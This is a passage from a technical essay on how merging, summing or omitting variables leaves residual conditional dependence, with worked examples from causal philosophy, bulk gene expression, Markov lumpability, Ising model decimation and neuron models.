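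Glymour's main objection is that no such factory exists. He compares Cartwright's argument to refuting special relativity by imagining an object that accelerates past the speed of light. He considers the principle that causes screen off their effects a very general empirical claim, somewhat like the claim that rabbits don't have opposable thumbs. It may have exceptions, but he thinks nobody has produced one from ordinary materials such as batteries, light bulbs or household chemicals. He adds that it is easy to produce merely apparent counterexamples, for example by collapsing a variable's values into a smaller set and ignoring that step, or by leaving out a common cause. By this standard, the leftover correlation between fever and rash is not evidence against the principle, because the doctor's category collapses the values of severity.

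Whether the objection succeeds depends on what kind of claim the principle is meant to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a clearly conceivable exception would be enough to undermine the principle if it were a conceptual truth about causes, but Glymour is right to ask for a real case if it is a generalisation about the actual world. The second reading is the relevant one for anyone running a test, since the expected dependence has to come from how diseases or weather actually behave.

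Gebharter and Retzlaff (2020), in *A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation*, survey other attempts to defend the principle by changing how the factory is described. One response is that "the factory is operating" is too coarse, and that a more detailed account of the process would restore screening off. Cartwright can reply that in her story, no more detailed account exists. Hausman and Woodward suggested that the description omits an intermediate event, the firing of the chemical process, which determines both products. Cartwright answered that she had never assumed such an event.

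A third proposal is that there is a hidden second common cause. Gebharter and Retzlaff cite an argument by Schurz against this. A hidden cause should normally leave the two products correlated even when the factory is idle, but they are independent then. Schurz's argument suggests checking ordinary data by calculating the residual separately for each value of the named cause. In the two-cause example above, the unnamed Y leaves a correlation of 0.33 at every exact value of X. If dependence appears only when the named cause is present, that suggests it comes from how that cause produces its effects.

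Hausman and Woodward also argue more generally, in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), that anyone who thinks causes can be used to manipulate their effects is already committed to the principle. They restated the argument in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), after Cartwright exposed gaps in it. In *From metaphysics to method* (2007), Cartwright still objects that their proof rests on a different premise, that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test.

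Gebharter and Retzlaff accept that such cases are possible, and trace the extra dependence to constraints on how a whole divides into parts. Suppose a stone on a mountain top breaks at random, and one piece falls down each side. The masses of the pieces must add up to the mass of the stone, so we can learn about one piece by weighing the other, even if we already knew everything about the stone. They say this dependence is not causal and should appear in the model as a separate kind of connection. Whether or not they are right, if A and B are shares of a fixed total, such as the time a patient spends on each of two wards during a ten-day stay, a finer description of the common cause is unlikely to make them independent.

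Entangled particles are a real case that is harder to dismiss. Papineau notes that experiments in the early 1980s confirmed correlations between measurements on pairs of these particles, and that the pattern of the correlations means no state of the particles' source could screen them off. This conclusion depends on further assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some of these are about the hypothetical common causes themselves and cannot be tested independently. Bohmian mechanics, a minority interpretation of quantum mechanics, restores screening off by describing the common cause in finer detail.

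### Finer descriptions that people could not use

Arntzenius raises a different objection, which is more relevant to human concepts. Even where a finer description restores independence, it may be far more detailed than the descriptions people use. In one of his examples, Cleopatra puts a single molecule of a deadly poison into each of a hundred goblets of wine and has a hundred slaves drink half a goblet each. If a slave swallows the molecule, both hands turn red before death. The reddening of one hand is therefore perfectly correlated with the reddening of the other, and the only earlier event that screens them off is the presence of the molecule in the half that the slave drank, which nobody at the party could see.

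His second example is a small ball floating in a cup of tea that someone keeps stirring. The surface is divided into quadrants numbered 1 to 4 in the direction of the stirring, and the ball starts in quadrant 1. A second later, it is about equally likely to be in quadrant 1 or quadrant 2. A is the event that the ball is then in quadrant 2 or 3, and B is the event that it is in quadrant 2 or 4. Each has a probability of about one half. If they were independent, both would occur about a quarter of the time, but they occur together about half the time, whenever the ball has moved to quadrant 2. Knowing the starting quadrant does not remove the correlation, although in classical physics knowing the positions and motions of all the molecules would.

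The trouble lies partly in the odd choice of events. A and B overlap, and Arntzenius allows that some correlations need no common cause because they merely reflect how we defined the events. A tester should watch for this in medical records, where "temperature above 39°C" and "needs medicine for fever" may be two labels for nearly the same fact.

But Arntzenius also argues that there is no general way to avoid such correlations. Proofs of the common cause principle tend to assume that the microscopic factors left out of a description are independent of one another. In a recent account, Papineau likewise derives screening off from deterministic laws with independent noise terms, which stand for the microscopic detail, and he claims the result only for quantities that such laws govern. Arntzenius shows that this independence cannot hold for every choice of variables. Suppose that high fever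 and extensive rash are independent among children of the same exact severity, and define a third variable, "the two signs agree", which is true if a child has both or neither. If 80% of these children have an extensive rash, the signs agree in 80% of those with a high fever and in 20% of those without, so fever and agreement are dependent even among children of the same exact severity.

*Common Causes and The Direction of Causation* (Weslake, 2005) describes a tension between reasons to apply the common cause principle at the macroscopic scale and reasons to apply it at the microscopic scale. A tester faces a similar tension. For "severe", a finer description is usually available, because doctors can grade cases more carefully or order a blood test. For the ball in the teacup, removing the dependence would require tracking the molecules, and a network variable that tracked them would no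 longer match what people mean by where the ball started.

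## Estimating the dependence created by summing or averaging many parts

Many human-level variables are totals or averages over many parts, such as the temperature of a room, a patient's total cholesterol or a country's unemployment rate. In the fever and rash estimates, dependence came from sorting a single cause into categories that were too broad. Totals can also create dependence, because two variables that are exactly independent given a third in every part can have totals that are dependent given the third variable's total.

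### Two cells

Biologists face this problem when they measure gene expression, the amount of RNA that cells make from each gene. A *bulk* measurement pools the RNA of many cells, so it gives one total per gene rather than the amount in each cell.

Suppose that in every cell, the expression of gene Y is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Genes X and Z both have expression 1 when Y is 1, and 0 otherwise. Within a cell, X and Z are independent given Y, because Y determines both. Now suppose we pool two cells and record only each gene's total expression.

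| Total of Y | Y in the two cells | Probability | Total of X | Total of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 2/9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 1/9 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 and 2 | 2/9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 2/9 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |

If the total of Y is 2, the totals of X and Z are both 2 with probability 1/3 and both 0 with probability 2/3, so they are perfectly correlated. Learning one gives 0.918 bits about the other. The total of Y is 2 a third of the time, and for its other values the totals of X and Z give no information about each other, so the conditional mutual information is 0.918/3, or about 0.31 bits.

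Only summing Y can break the conditional independence. Coarse-graining X and Z cannot add information, so their totals would still be independent if we knew Y in each cell. We would only need to know how many cells had each value of Y, because it doesn't matter which cells they were.

The general condition appears in Luo, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data*. If X and Z are independent given Y in each cell, their totals are independent given the total of Y if and only if, for every pair of values x and z,

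Cov( P(total of X = x | Y in every cell), P(total of Z = z | Y in every cell) | total of Y ) = 0.

This is the law of total covariance again, with probabilities in place of means, so it also covers dependence between totals that are uncorrelated. In the example, the probability that the total of X is 2 equals 1 if both cells have Y = 1, and 0 if one cell has Y = 0 and the other has Y = 2. The same is true for the total of Z. When the total of Y is 2, the covariance of these two probabilities is therefore 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.22, so the condition fails.

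### Pooling more cells

The effect generally does not average out, even over thousands of cells. Suppose we add noise to the example, so that X and Z are each 1 with probability 0.9 when Y is 1 and 0.1 otherwise, independently given Y. The residual dependence is zero in a single cell, rises to 0.17 bits for the totals of two cells, and approaches 0.34 bits as the number of cells grows.

We can calculate this limit from the behaviour of a single cell. Summing n independent cells multiplies every variance and covariance by n, which leaves the correlations unchanged, as Chu, Glymour and colleagues (2003) used in *A statistical problem for inference to regulatory structure*. The totals of many cells also follow an approximately normal distribution. For normal variables, conditional mutual information depends only on the *partial correlation* ρ, which is the correlation between X and Z after we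 subtract from each its best straight-line prediction from Y:

residual dependence ≈ −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits.

In a single cell, knowing Y removes all the dependence between X and Z, but subtracting the best straight-line fit in Y from each may not, because the line misses any curvature in how they respond to Y. The partial correlation comes entirely from curvature that X and Z share. In the noisy example, X and Z are most likely to be 1 at the middle value of Y, so the best straight line is flat and the partial correlation equals the ordinary correlation between X and Z, which is 0.61.

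Milder curvature leaves much less residual dependence. Suppose Y is normal with variance 1, and X and Z each equal Y + cY² plus independent noise with variance 1. If c is 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.33 and the residual dependence is 0.085 bits. If c is 0.2, they fall to 0.07 and 0.004 bits. The copy of the evaluator's vote left 0.013 bits, so 0.085 is several times that amount and 0.004 is about a third of it. A tester who knows only that a relation is nonlinear therefore can't tell whether the residual dependence matters.

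### When a total is enough

If X responds linearly to Y, it has no curvature in common with Z, so the partial correlation is zero however Z responds to Y. Chu and colleagues prove an exact version for any number of cells. If an effect is a linear function of its direct causes plus independent noise, then given the causes' totals, the effect's total is independent of everything the effect does not influence, because only the summed noise can still vary. Luo and colleagues' result for linear systems assumes that both X and Z are linear in Y, although linearity in X is enough.

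The same exception applies to sums and averages over time, such as a day's total ice cream sales and its average temperature. Fan, Gong and Zhang (2024), in *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Temporally Aggregated I.I.D. Data*, show that a chain or a fork can lose its conditional independence when we sum its variables over many points in time, but that partial linearity is enough to preserve it.

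Chu and colleagues cite a proof by Danks and Glymour that chains and forks of yes-or-no variables keep their conditional independencies when the variables are summed over cells. If Y is either on or off in each cell, its total gives the number of cells that are on, and the only missing information is which ones. The guarantee fails when it takes two variables to screen off X from Z, because their totals give the number of cells where each one is on, but not the number where both are.

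These results assume that every sample contains the same number of cells. In practice the number varies, as a referee pointed out to Chu and colleagues, who were unsure whether different samples would then share the same conditional associations. Conditional independence can then fail even when the relations are linear. If each cell makes some X and some Z regardless of Y, samples with more cells will have more of both, so the number of cells becomes a common cause that the total of Y doesn't fully capture. Using averages removes most of this problem, although the averages of X and Z are both noisier in small samples.

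### Bulk gene expression

Biologists have good reason to want these independencies to hold after summing over cells. Many methods for inferring which genes regulate which look for conditional independencies in expression data, and bulk data are cheaper and less noisy than single-cell measurements. Chu and colleagues raised the problem when only bulk data were available. They argued that apparent successes at the time often came from simulations that mistakenly left out the summing.

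Their counterexample imitates a well-studied sea urchin gene, Endo16, whose expression depends on switches multiplied by linear functions of other inputs. In each cell, X is a whole number from 0 to 4, Y equals X², and Z equals Y if a switch is on and 0 if it is off. Each switch is on independently with probability p. Suppose we pool four cells and find that the total of Y is 16. If the total of X is 4, one cell has X = 4 and the others have 0, so the total of Z is 16 if that one cell's switch is on, which has probability p. If the total of X is 8, all four cells have X = 2, so the total of Z is 16 only if all four switches are on, which has probability p⁴. For p = 0.5, these probabilities are 0.5 and about 0.06, so the totals of X and Z are dependent given the total of Y, even though X and Z are independent given Y within each cell.

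Luo and colleagues set out two conditions that bulk data must meet to reveal the causal relations inside cells. *Conditional-independence consistency* requires the totals to have the same conditional independencies as the genes in a single cell. *Functional-form consistency* requires the totals to follow the same type of equation as the single-cell values. For example, if one gene's expression is f(cause) + noise in each cell, its total must be h(total cause) + noise for some function h. This fails if f squares its input, because two cells with cause values of 1 and 1 produce a total of 2, while cells with 0 and 2 produce 4, although the cause totals 2 in both cases. Luo and colleagues prove that when the pooling is a sum or a weighted sum, functional-form consistency holds only for straight-line functions. The same restriction applies to a more flexible model in which another function acts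 after the noise is added.

They then simulated single-cell data and pooled it by taking the mean or the median. The nonlinear relations included exponentials, powers and sine waves. The table shows how often, over 1,000 runs per setting, a test correctly found two effects of a common cause to be independent given that cause.

| Relation between genes | Pooling method | Correct before pooling | Correct after pooling |
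|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean | 0.943 | 0.932 |
| Linear | Median | 0.960 | 0.256 |
| Nonlinear | Mean | 0.846 | 0.402 |
| Nonlinear | Median | 0.865 | 0.617 |

At this threshold, a well-behaved test is right 95% of the time when the variables are truly independent, so taking the mean barely reduced the test's accuracy for linear relations. With nonlinear relations, the test already made too many errors before pooling, so averaging explains only part of the shortfall from 95% to 40%. The result for linear relations and medians is a useful warning because a median looks like a harmless substitute for a mean.

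The test correctly found two separate causes of one effect to be unconditionally independent in about 95% of runs in every setting. This is expected, because variables that are independent in every cell have independent totals. Pooling can also hide a real dependence. Two such causes should be dependent given their shared effect, even after pooling, but when relations were nonlinear and values were averaged, the test detected this dependence in only 51% of runs, compared with 93% before pooling.

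Luo and colleagues tested whether relations between real genes are nearly linear, using two microarray datasets (585 and 1,240 samples) and two bulk RNA sequencing datasets (260 and 518 samples). They kept up to 5,000 of the most variable genes in each dataset and fitted smooth curves to predict one gene from another. They scored each curve by how much flexibility the fit needed and how far it departed from the nearest straight line. Most pairs of genes scored low on both measures, and scores in four single-cell datasets were even more concentrated near zero. Luo and colleagues suggest that pooling makes relations look straighter than they are in cells, because totals are closer to normally distributed.

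This is a reason not to assume linearity, but weaker evidence than the theorems. A curve fitted to two genes may not describe how either regulates the other, since they may be connected only through other genes. The RNA sequencing values were also logarithms, and taking the logarithm of two linearly related quantities usually makes their relation curved. The study also does not estimate how many bits of dependence the curvature would leave, which can range from negligible to large.

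### Parts that count differently

So far every cell has followed the same equation. If the parts have effects of different sizes, knowing their plain total can fail to remove the dependence, even when everything is linear. *Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables* (Wahl, Ninad and Runge, 2023) gives an example in which W₁ and W₂ are independent causes, and A and B each equal W₁ + 2W₂ plus independent noise. If all the causes and noise terms have variance 1, the correlation between A and B is 0.83. Given the plain total W₁ + W₂, the correlation falls to 0.33, which corresponds to 0.085 bits of mutual information. Given the weighted total W₁ + 2W₂, A and B are independent.

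Total cholesterol is the standard medical example. It combines low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which are usually said to have opposite effects on heart disease. Suppose, as an extreme case, that LDL and HDL are independent, and that two signs of heart disease each equal LDL minus HDL plus independent noise, with LDL, HDL and each noise term having variance 1. The correlation between the signs is then 0.67. Total cholesterol is uncorrelated with the difference between LDL and HDL, so knowing it leaves the correlation at 0.67, which corresponds to 0.42 bits of mutual information. A network variable that removed this dependence would have to track something like the difference, so it would match total cholesterol poorly.

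The same cancellation affects causal claims. According to Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, studies of total cholesterol and heart disease have reached conflicting conclusions because the result depends on the mix of LDL and HDL. If a diet raises total cholesterol by ten points, we cannot predict how the risk of heart disease will change without knowing whether LDL or HDL went up.

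### Two shops with the same records

Zhu and colleagues show that this ambiguity affects the size of an effect and can also determine whether two totals appear *confounded*, meaning that the relation we observe between them differs from the one we would see if someone set one of them.

A shop sells two products at prices p₁ and p₂. The numbers sold, X₁ and X₂, are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ₁² and σ₂². The owner wants to know how total revenue, R = p₁X₁ + p₂X₂, depends on the total number sold, S = X₁ + X₂.

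The owner of shop A sets total sales to s by choosing X₁ and X₂ at random from the combinations that normally occur when total sales are s. The revenue then follows the line we would get by fitting past records:

R = βS + N, where β = (p₁σ₁² + p₂σ₂²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

and N is independent of S. This owner concludes that sales and revenue are not confounded.

The owner of shop B lets product 1 sell as usual and adjusts the advertising for product 2 until total sales reach s. For this owner, the relevant equation is

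R = p₂S + (p₁ − p₂)X₁.

The last term is correlated with S in the records because X₁ is part of S, so owner B concludes that sales of product 1 confound the relation. Suppose the prices are $10 and $2, and sales of product 2 have three times the variance of sales of product 1. In the records, an extra sale goes with $4 more revenue on average. Owner A's method reproduces this figure, but owner B gains only $2 per extra sale.

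Both equations are true of the same records, but they differ in what stays fixed while the total changes. Total sales is only one of the two numbers needed to describe the sales fully. Owner B holds X₁ fixed. A company that expands into another country with similar customers would instead hold the average price fixed, and its revenue would be total sales multiplied by that price. We cannot determine from the records alone which of these counts as changing only total sales.

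Zhu and colleagues call owner A's method the *natural macro-intervention*. In general, it sets the parts at random according to their usual distribution given the total. If the parts and the effect have no confounding to begin with, this always restores agreement between what we observe and what happens when we intervene:

P(R | set S to s) = sum over x₁, x₂ of P(R | x₁, x₂) × P(x₁, x₂ | S = s) = P(R | S = s).

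The method requires no equations for the individual parts, only the knowledge that they are unconfounded. But the answer applies only where the mix of parts is the usual one. Another shop with different customers could have the same prices and a different β. The method can also be expensive, since a retailer with thousands of shampoos would have to steer the sales of each one towards a randomly drawn target.

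In some physical systems, this effort is unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues note that for a gas in equilibrium, the distribution of microscopic states is the same whether someone set the volume or only observed it. The same need not hold for cholesterol, because a drug may change LDL and HDL in proportions that seldom occur in untreated patients.

Residual dependence between totals is a sign that the effect of setting a total is ambiguous. Suppose X affects Z only through Y, and we want to set the total of Y. We could use the mix of parts that is usual for that total, or the mix that is usual for that total among samples with the same total of X. Zhu and colleagues prove that these two choices have the same effect on the total of Z if and only if the totals of X and Z are independent given the total of Y. A tester can check this independence without measuring any individual part. If it fails,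 the total of Y has no single natural effect on the total of Z, and a graph of the totals needs an extra arrow from X to Z.

Even the direction of causation between two averages can depend on which parts someone changes. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives an example in which X₁ causes Y₁ and Y₂ causes X₂. Someone who changes X₁ will find that the average of the X's affects the average of the Y's, while someone who can change only X₂ and Y₂ will conclude the reverse.

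### Keeping groups whole

These difficulties come from replacing many numbers with one. Wahl and colleagues instead group variables but keep every member's value. They draw an arrow from one group to another whenever any member of the first affects a member of the second. In Janzing and Garrido Mejia's example, this gives arrows in both directions between the X's and the Y's, so the conflict stays visible.

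Wahl and colleagues prove that if the detailed graph correctly implies independencies among single variables, then the graph of groups correctly implies independencies among whole groups. Any route by which one variable could carry information about another passes through a series of groups, so whatever blocks every route in the coarse graph also blocks every route in the detailed one. The result holds even with feedback loops and hidden common causes, provided we use a suitable rule for reading independencies from the graph. Summing a group's variables cannot add information, so we can also replace the two groups we are comparing with their sums, as long as we still condition on all the individual variables in the third group.

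The reverse inference is less reliable, because a graph of groups can show a connected path where no influence passes. For example, if W affects only Y₁, only Y₂ affects Z, and Y₁ and Y₂ are unrelated, then W and Z are independent, but the coarse graph still contains a chain from W through the Y's to Z. Wahl and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the members of each group are sufficiently well connected to one another.

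Keeping groups whole makes tests of conditional independence unreliable when the groups contain many variables. To test whether sea surface temperatures in the Pacific affect air pressure over the Atlantic, for example, a climate scientist may have to condition on readings from hundreds of grid points. As a compromise, Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, score a summary by how well the independencies among the summarised variables agree with the results of tests on the whole groups. Their procedure, Adag, then adjusts the summary until the score is high enough, for instance by keeping several numbers per region instead of one average. Climate scientists can use whichever summary works best, but someone testing whether a network represents total cholesterol has to use the total that doctors use and estimate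 the dependence it leaves.

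## Estimating the dependence left by omitted history and distant parts

A doctor may assume that once she knows a patient's condition today, knowing yesterday's doesn't help her predict tomorrow's. A forecaster may assume that the weather at one station depends on the rest of the country only through the nearest stations. These are also claims of conditional independence, the first given the patient's present condition and the second given the weather at the nearest stations. Such claims can hold exactly in a detailed description but fail once we merge some states or leave out some places.

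### A cycle with two states merged

Suppose a system cycles through three states, from a to b to c and back to a. Today's state determines tomorrow's, so earlier states add no information about tomorrow. If a is a day of health, and b and c are the first and second days of a two-day illness, merging b and c leaves only the categories "healthy" and "ill".

The record then repeats the sequence healthy, ill, ill. On a healthy day, the patient was ill yesterday and will be ill tomorrow, so yesterday's category gives no information about tomorrow's. On an ill day, the patient will be ill tomorrow if they were healthy yesterday, and healthy tomorrow if they were ill yesterday. These two cases are equally likely, so yesterday's category gives one bit of information about tomorrow's. Two thirds of all days are ill days, so the residual dependence, averaged over all days, is two thirds of a bit. A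 network variable could remove this dependence only by distinguishing the first day of illness from the second, and it would then be finer than "ill".

Real illnesses vary in length. If the system stays where it is on half of its steps, chosen at random, the dependence between yesterday's and tomorrow's category given today's falls to 0.08 bits. The table shows how uncertain tomorrow's category is, in bits, given different information about the system.

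| What we know | Strict cycle | Cycle with random delays |
|---|---|---|
| Today's category | 0.667 | 0.874 |
| Today's category and all earlier ones | 0 | 0.785 |
| Today's exact state | 0 | 0.667 |

In the strict cycle, knowing yesterday's category recovers all the information lost by merging states. With random delays, it recovers 0.08 bits, and the whole earlier record adds less than 0.01 bits more. Another 0.12 bits can be recovered only by knowing the exact state, because a patient who has been ill for three days could still be in either stage.

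### When a merged process keeps its independence

A process is *Markov* if its past and future are independent given its present state. Merging states can destroy this property. *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (Jost, 2018) points out that past states can then improve predictions at the coarse level, even though they are useless at the detailed level.

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes when merging states into categories preserves the Markov property. A Markov process is *strongly lumpable* for a given set of categories if the merged process is Markov, with the same transition probabilities, whatever the starting distribution over states. This requires all states within a category to have the same probability of moving to any given category at the next step. In the illness example, patients would have to be equally likely to recover after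 any day of illness. The process is *weakly lumpable* if the merged process is Markov for at least one starting distribution.

For example, suppose an illness takes a mild or a serious form with equal probability each day, regardless of its form the day before. The mild form ends overnight with probability 0.9 and the serious form with probability 0.1. On average, half of ill patients recover each night, however long they have been ill, so the record of "healthy" and "ill" is Markov. But knowing today's form gives 0.53 bits about whether an ill patient will recover. The process is weakly but not strongly lumpable, because if all patients start with the mild form, 90% of them will recover on the first night.

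A table like the one above shows whether each condition holds. Rosas and colleagues give the criteria for processes that are in a steady state, can reach every state from every other and do not repeat with a fixed period. Strong lumpability holds exactly when today's category predicts tomorrow's category as well as today's exact state does. Weak lumpability holds exactly when today's category predicts tomorrow's as well as the whole record of categories does. The cycle with random delays fails both tests.

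*Informational closure* is a closely related condition, under which the detailed description doesn't help predict future categories beyond what the forecaster already knows. Jost assumes that the forecaster knows only the present category. Closure in this sense amounts to strong lumpability under the conditions just listed, and *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) notes that it makes the merged process Markov, although the merged process can be Markov without closure. Rosas and colleagues, like the more recent *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025), assume that the forecaster knows the whole record of categories. The strict three-state cycle is closed in this second sense but is not lumpable. The same is true of a four-state cycle merged into two pairs, an example from Rosas and colleagues.

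A tester therefore has to ask which past the doctor meant. If she meant that yesterday's label, "ill" or "healthy", is irrelevant given today's, weak lumpability is enough. If she meant that yesterday's blood test is irrelevant too, she usually needs strong lumpability, because the blood test may reveal the exact state.

Some natural coarse variables do meet the stronger condition. In the Ehrenfest model of a gas, n molecules are divided between two connected chambers. At each step, we pick a molecule at random and move it to the other chamber with probability q. If the first chamber holds z molecules, it loses one with probability qz/n, whichever molecules they are. The number in each chamber is therefore strongly lumpable. The same holds for a walker on a network of communities if all links within communities have one strength and all links between them have another. The walker's current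 community then determines the probability of each community coming next, regardless of the walker's exact position. But this depends on the symmetry between positions, and Rosas and colleagues note that most ways of merging states destroy the Markov property.

### Removing every second spin

Leaving out parts of a system that extends in space has a similar effect, which physicists have worked out in detail for the *Ising model*, a simple model of a magnet. It consists of spins, each with the value +1 or −1, arranged in a line or on a grid. The probability of a configuration is proportional to

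exp( g × sum of s × s′ over all neighbouring pairs ),

where s and s′ are the values of two neighbouring spins. The *coupling* g measures how strongly neighbours tend to agree, and it is larger at lower temperatures. Once we know a spin's neighbours, the spin is independent of all the others.

Suppose we keep only every second spin in a line. The spin s₂ affects the probability only through its neighbours s₁ and s₃, so we can add up the contributions of its two values:

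exp( g(s₁ + s₃) ) + exp( −g(s₁ + s₃) ) = 2 cosh( g(s₁ + s₃) ).

This equals 2 cosh 2g if s₁ and s₃ agree and 2 if they differ. Because there are only two cases, we can write it as a constant times exp(g′s₁s₃), where g′ = ½ ln cosh 2g. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a graduate course in quantum mechanics, derives the same rule. The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain with a weaker coupling, 0.15 if g was 0.4. Each is still independent of the rest given its two new neighbours, so omitting half the spins creates no residual dependence.

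On a square grid, we can remove every second spin in a chequerboard pattern, like taking away the black squares. Each removed spin had four neighbours, s₁ to s₄ in order around it, and all of them remain. Adding up its two values gives 2 cosh( g(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) ), which has three possible values, depending on whether all four spins agree, one differs from the others, or they split two against two. A single coupling between pairs cannot match all three. We need a constant A, a coupling B for each of the six pairs and a coupling C for the product of all four spins:

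- all four agree: ln(2 cosh 4g) = A + 6B + C
- one differs: ln(2 cosh 2g) = A − C
- two against two: ln 2 = A − 2B + C

Subtracting the last equation from the first gives 8B = ln cosh 4g. Substituting this into the other two gives C = (1/8)(ln cosh 4g − 4 ln cosh 2g).

The remaining spins form a square grid turned by 45 degrees. Two spins adjacent on the new grid shared two removed neighbours, so their coupling is 2B. Two spins on opposite sides of a removed spin shared only that one, so their coupling is B. For g = 0.4, the three couplings are as follows.

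| Spins on the new grid | Formula | Value at g = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | ¼ ln cosh 4g | 0.24 |
| Diagonal neighbours | (1/8) ln cosh 4g | 0.12 |
| Four spins around a gap | (1/8)(ln cosh 4g − 4 ln cosh 2g) | −0.03 |

The diagonal and four-spin couplings did not exist on the original grid. Each spin now interacts with eight others instead of four, as *Absence of Phase Transition for Antiferromagnetic Potts Models* describes for a related family of models. If the spins were weather stations, a forecaster with data from the full network would need only the nearest stations to predict the weather at any one of them, but would also need more distant stations if half of the network were missing.

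To express the diagonal coupling in bits, suppose we know every remaining spin except two opposite ones, s₁ and s₃. If s₂ and s₄ differ, they cancel in the sum, and s₁ and s₃ interact with strength B − C, or about 0.15. If the other neighbours of s₁ and s₃ favour neither value, the dependence between the two spins is about 0.015 bits, slightly more than remained between two weather instruments given the evaluator's majority vote.

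After one round of removing spins, we can restore exact independence by conditioning on all eight neighbours. Independence is harder to restore after a second round, because the diagonal couplings link the spins we would remove next. We can no longer sum over those spins separately, and the result generally includes longer-range couplings.

Physicists who repeat the procedure therefore drop or combine some couplings, and their results show how much a modest residual can matter. A large square grid becomes ordered, with most spins pointing the same way, when g exceeds about 0.441. If we kept only the nearest-neighbour coupling, ¼ ln cosh 4g, it would shrink at every step whatever its starting value, and we would wrongly conclude that the grid never becomes ordered. *A New Approach to Real Space Renormalization Group Treatment of Ising Model* (Kaya, 2018) describes an earlier method by Kadanoff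 that ignores the four-spin coupling, uses the sum of the other two, (3/8) ln cosh 4g, and predicts ordering above about 0.507. Kaya's own approximation puts the threshold at 0.483, about 10% too high.

### Slow variables and distant regions

The residual is often small if the discarded detail changes much faster than the coarse variable. In a modified illness example, a healthy patient falls ill with probability 0.01 each day and always starts in stage b. Each day, a patient in stage c recovers with probability 0.02, and ill patients who don't recover move to b or c at random. An illness lasts about a hundred days on average, and after its first day, the earlier record carries almost no information about the present stage. The dependence between yesterday's and tomorrow's category given today's is less than 0.0001 bits, although today's exact stage would still add about 0.005 bits about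 tomorrow's category.

Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case, in which one component of a system's state almost certainly stays the same over some number of steps while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. The states at the beginning and end are then approximately independent given the component that stayed the same. For a walker who rarely leaves a community, that component is the community, and the rest is the position within it. The interval has to be long enough for the rest to mix. If the part that mixes is normally distributed and its correlation with its starting value halves at each step, it leaves 0.21 bits of dependence after one step but only 0.0007 bits after five.

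Distance in space can weaken dependence, as time can. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a gas at equilibrium, their standard illustration of a natural latent. Because the molecules move chaotically, they expect the detailed states of two regions to be approximately independent given the temperature, provided the regions are not too close together. Such dependence can fade quickly. In the Ising chain, the correlation between two spins r places apart is (tanh g)^r. At g = 0.4, neighbours share 0.11 bits of information, while spins five places apart share less than 0.0001 bits.

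The dependence between regions is also affected by how we define the temperature. If we calculate it from the total energy of an isolated gas, the regions' energies have to add up to a fixed amount, like the pieces of the broken stone. If we divide the gas into two halves, the energy of one half determines the energy of the other. With ten equal regions, the energies of any two have a correlation of −1/9, which corresponds to about 0.009 bits. With a thousand, the dependence between any two is less than a millionth of a bit.

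Some systems have no distance beyond which dependence becomes negligible. Jost contrasts systems whose correlations decay exponentially with those whose correlations follow a power law and so appear at practically every scale. A square Ising grid has power-law correlations when its coupling is exactly at the threshold for ordering. The tester should therefore check how quickly dependence falls with distance or time before treating two measurements as far enough apart to ignore their dependence.

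### Neurons described at different resolutions

*How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) shows that a coarser description need not have simpler dependencies. The study responds to an analysis by Lynn, in which *direct* dependencies on relatively few other neurons explained more than 90% of the uncertainty about a neuron's activity in recordings from mice. In a direct model, each input contributes separately to the log-odds that the neuron fires. *Higher-order* dependence is whatever the best direct model misses, such as an effect that occurs only when several inputs are active together. Dehghani used small artificial systems whose probabilities can be calculated exactly, rather than new recordings.

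In one system, three variables each equal +1 or −1, and the probability of a configuration depends only on their product. Any two of the variables are independent, but the second and third together give 0.823 bits of information about the first. A single variable that records whether the second and third agree gives the same 0.823 bits, so replacing them with it turns a higher-order dependence into a dependence between two variables. A variable that records only whether both are +1 gives 0.261 bits.

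Dehghani proves that coarse-graining cannot increase the higher-order part if the best direct model remains a direct model afterwards. Without this condition, the higher-order part can increase, as it does when we take a spin on the Ising grid and its four neighbours on their own, then remove the central spin. Given the central spin, the four neighbours are independent, so a direct model is enough to predict each of them. Without it, predicting one neighbour from the other three requires a term for the product of those three. The higher-order part rises from zero, although at g = 0.4 it is less than 0.001 bits.

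In Dehghani's model of a neuron, the higher-order part does fall. Six independent inputs arrive on two branches, three on each. The neuron fires with probability 0.06, plus 0.40 for each branch on which all three inputs are active. An observer at the branches sees only the number of active inputs on each branch, capped at two, so two active inputs look the same as three. An observer at the cell body sees only the average of the two capped counts.

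| What the observer records | Information about firing (bits) | Part that the best direct model misses (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All six inputs | 0.157 | 0.071 |
| Two branch totals | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| Average of the branch totals | 0.024 | 0 |

The share of the available information that a direct model captures rises from 55% to 96% and then to 100%, but the neuron still works by detecting three inputs at once. The share reaches 100% because only one variable remains, with no other to interact with. By then, 85% of the original information has been lost. A tester who reports only the share that a simple model explains could therefore mistake lost information for a simple mechanism.

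The share also depends on how often each case appears in the data. Dehghani cites Safaai and Sabatini's work on hippocampal recordings, in which direct terms accounted for a median of 75% of the explanatory power when input patterns were weighted by their recorded frequencies. With balanced weights, the figure fell to 46%, although the neurons' responses to each pattern were the same.

Still, a coarse description that predicts well does limit the residual dependence, whatever it leaves out. For any omitted variable U,

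I(Y; U | X) ≤ H(Y | X),

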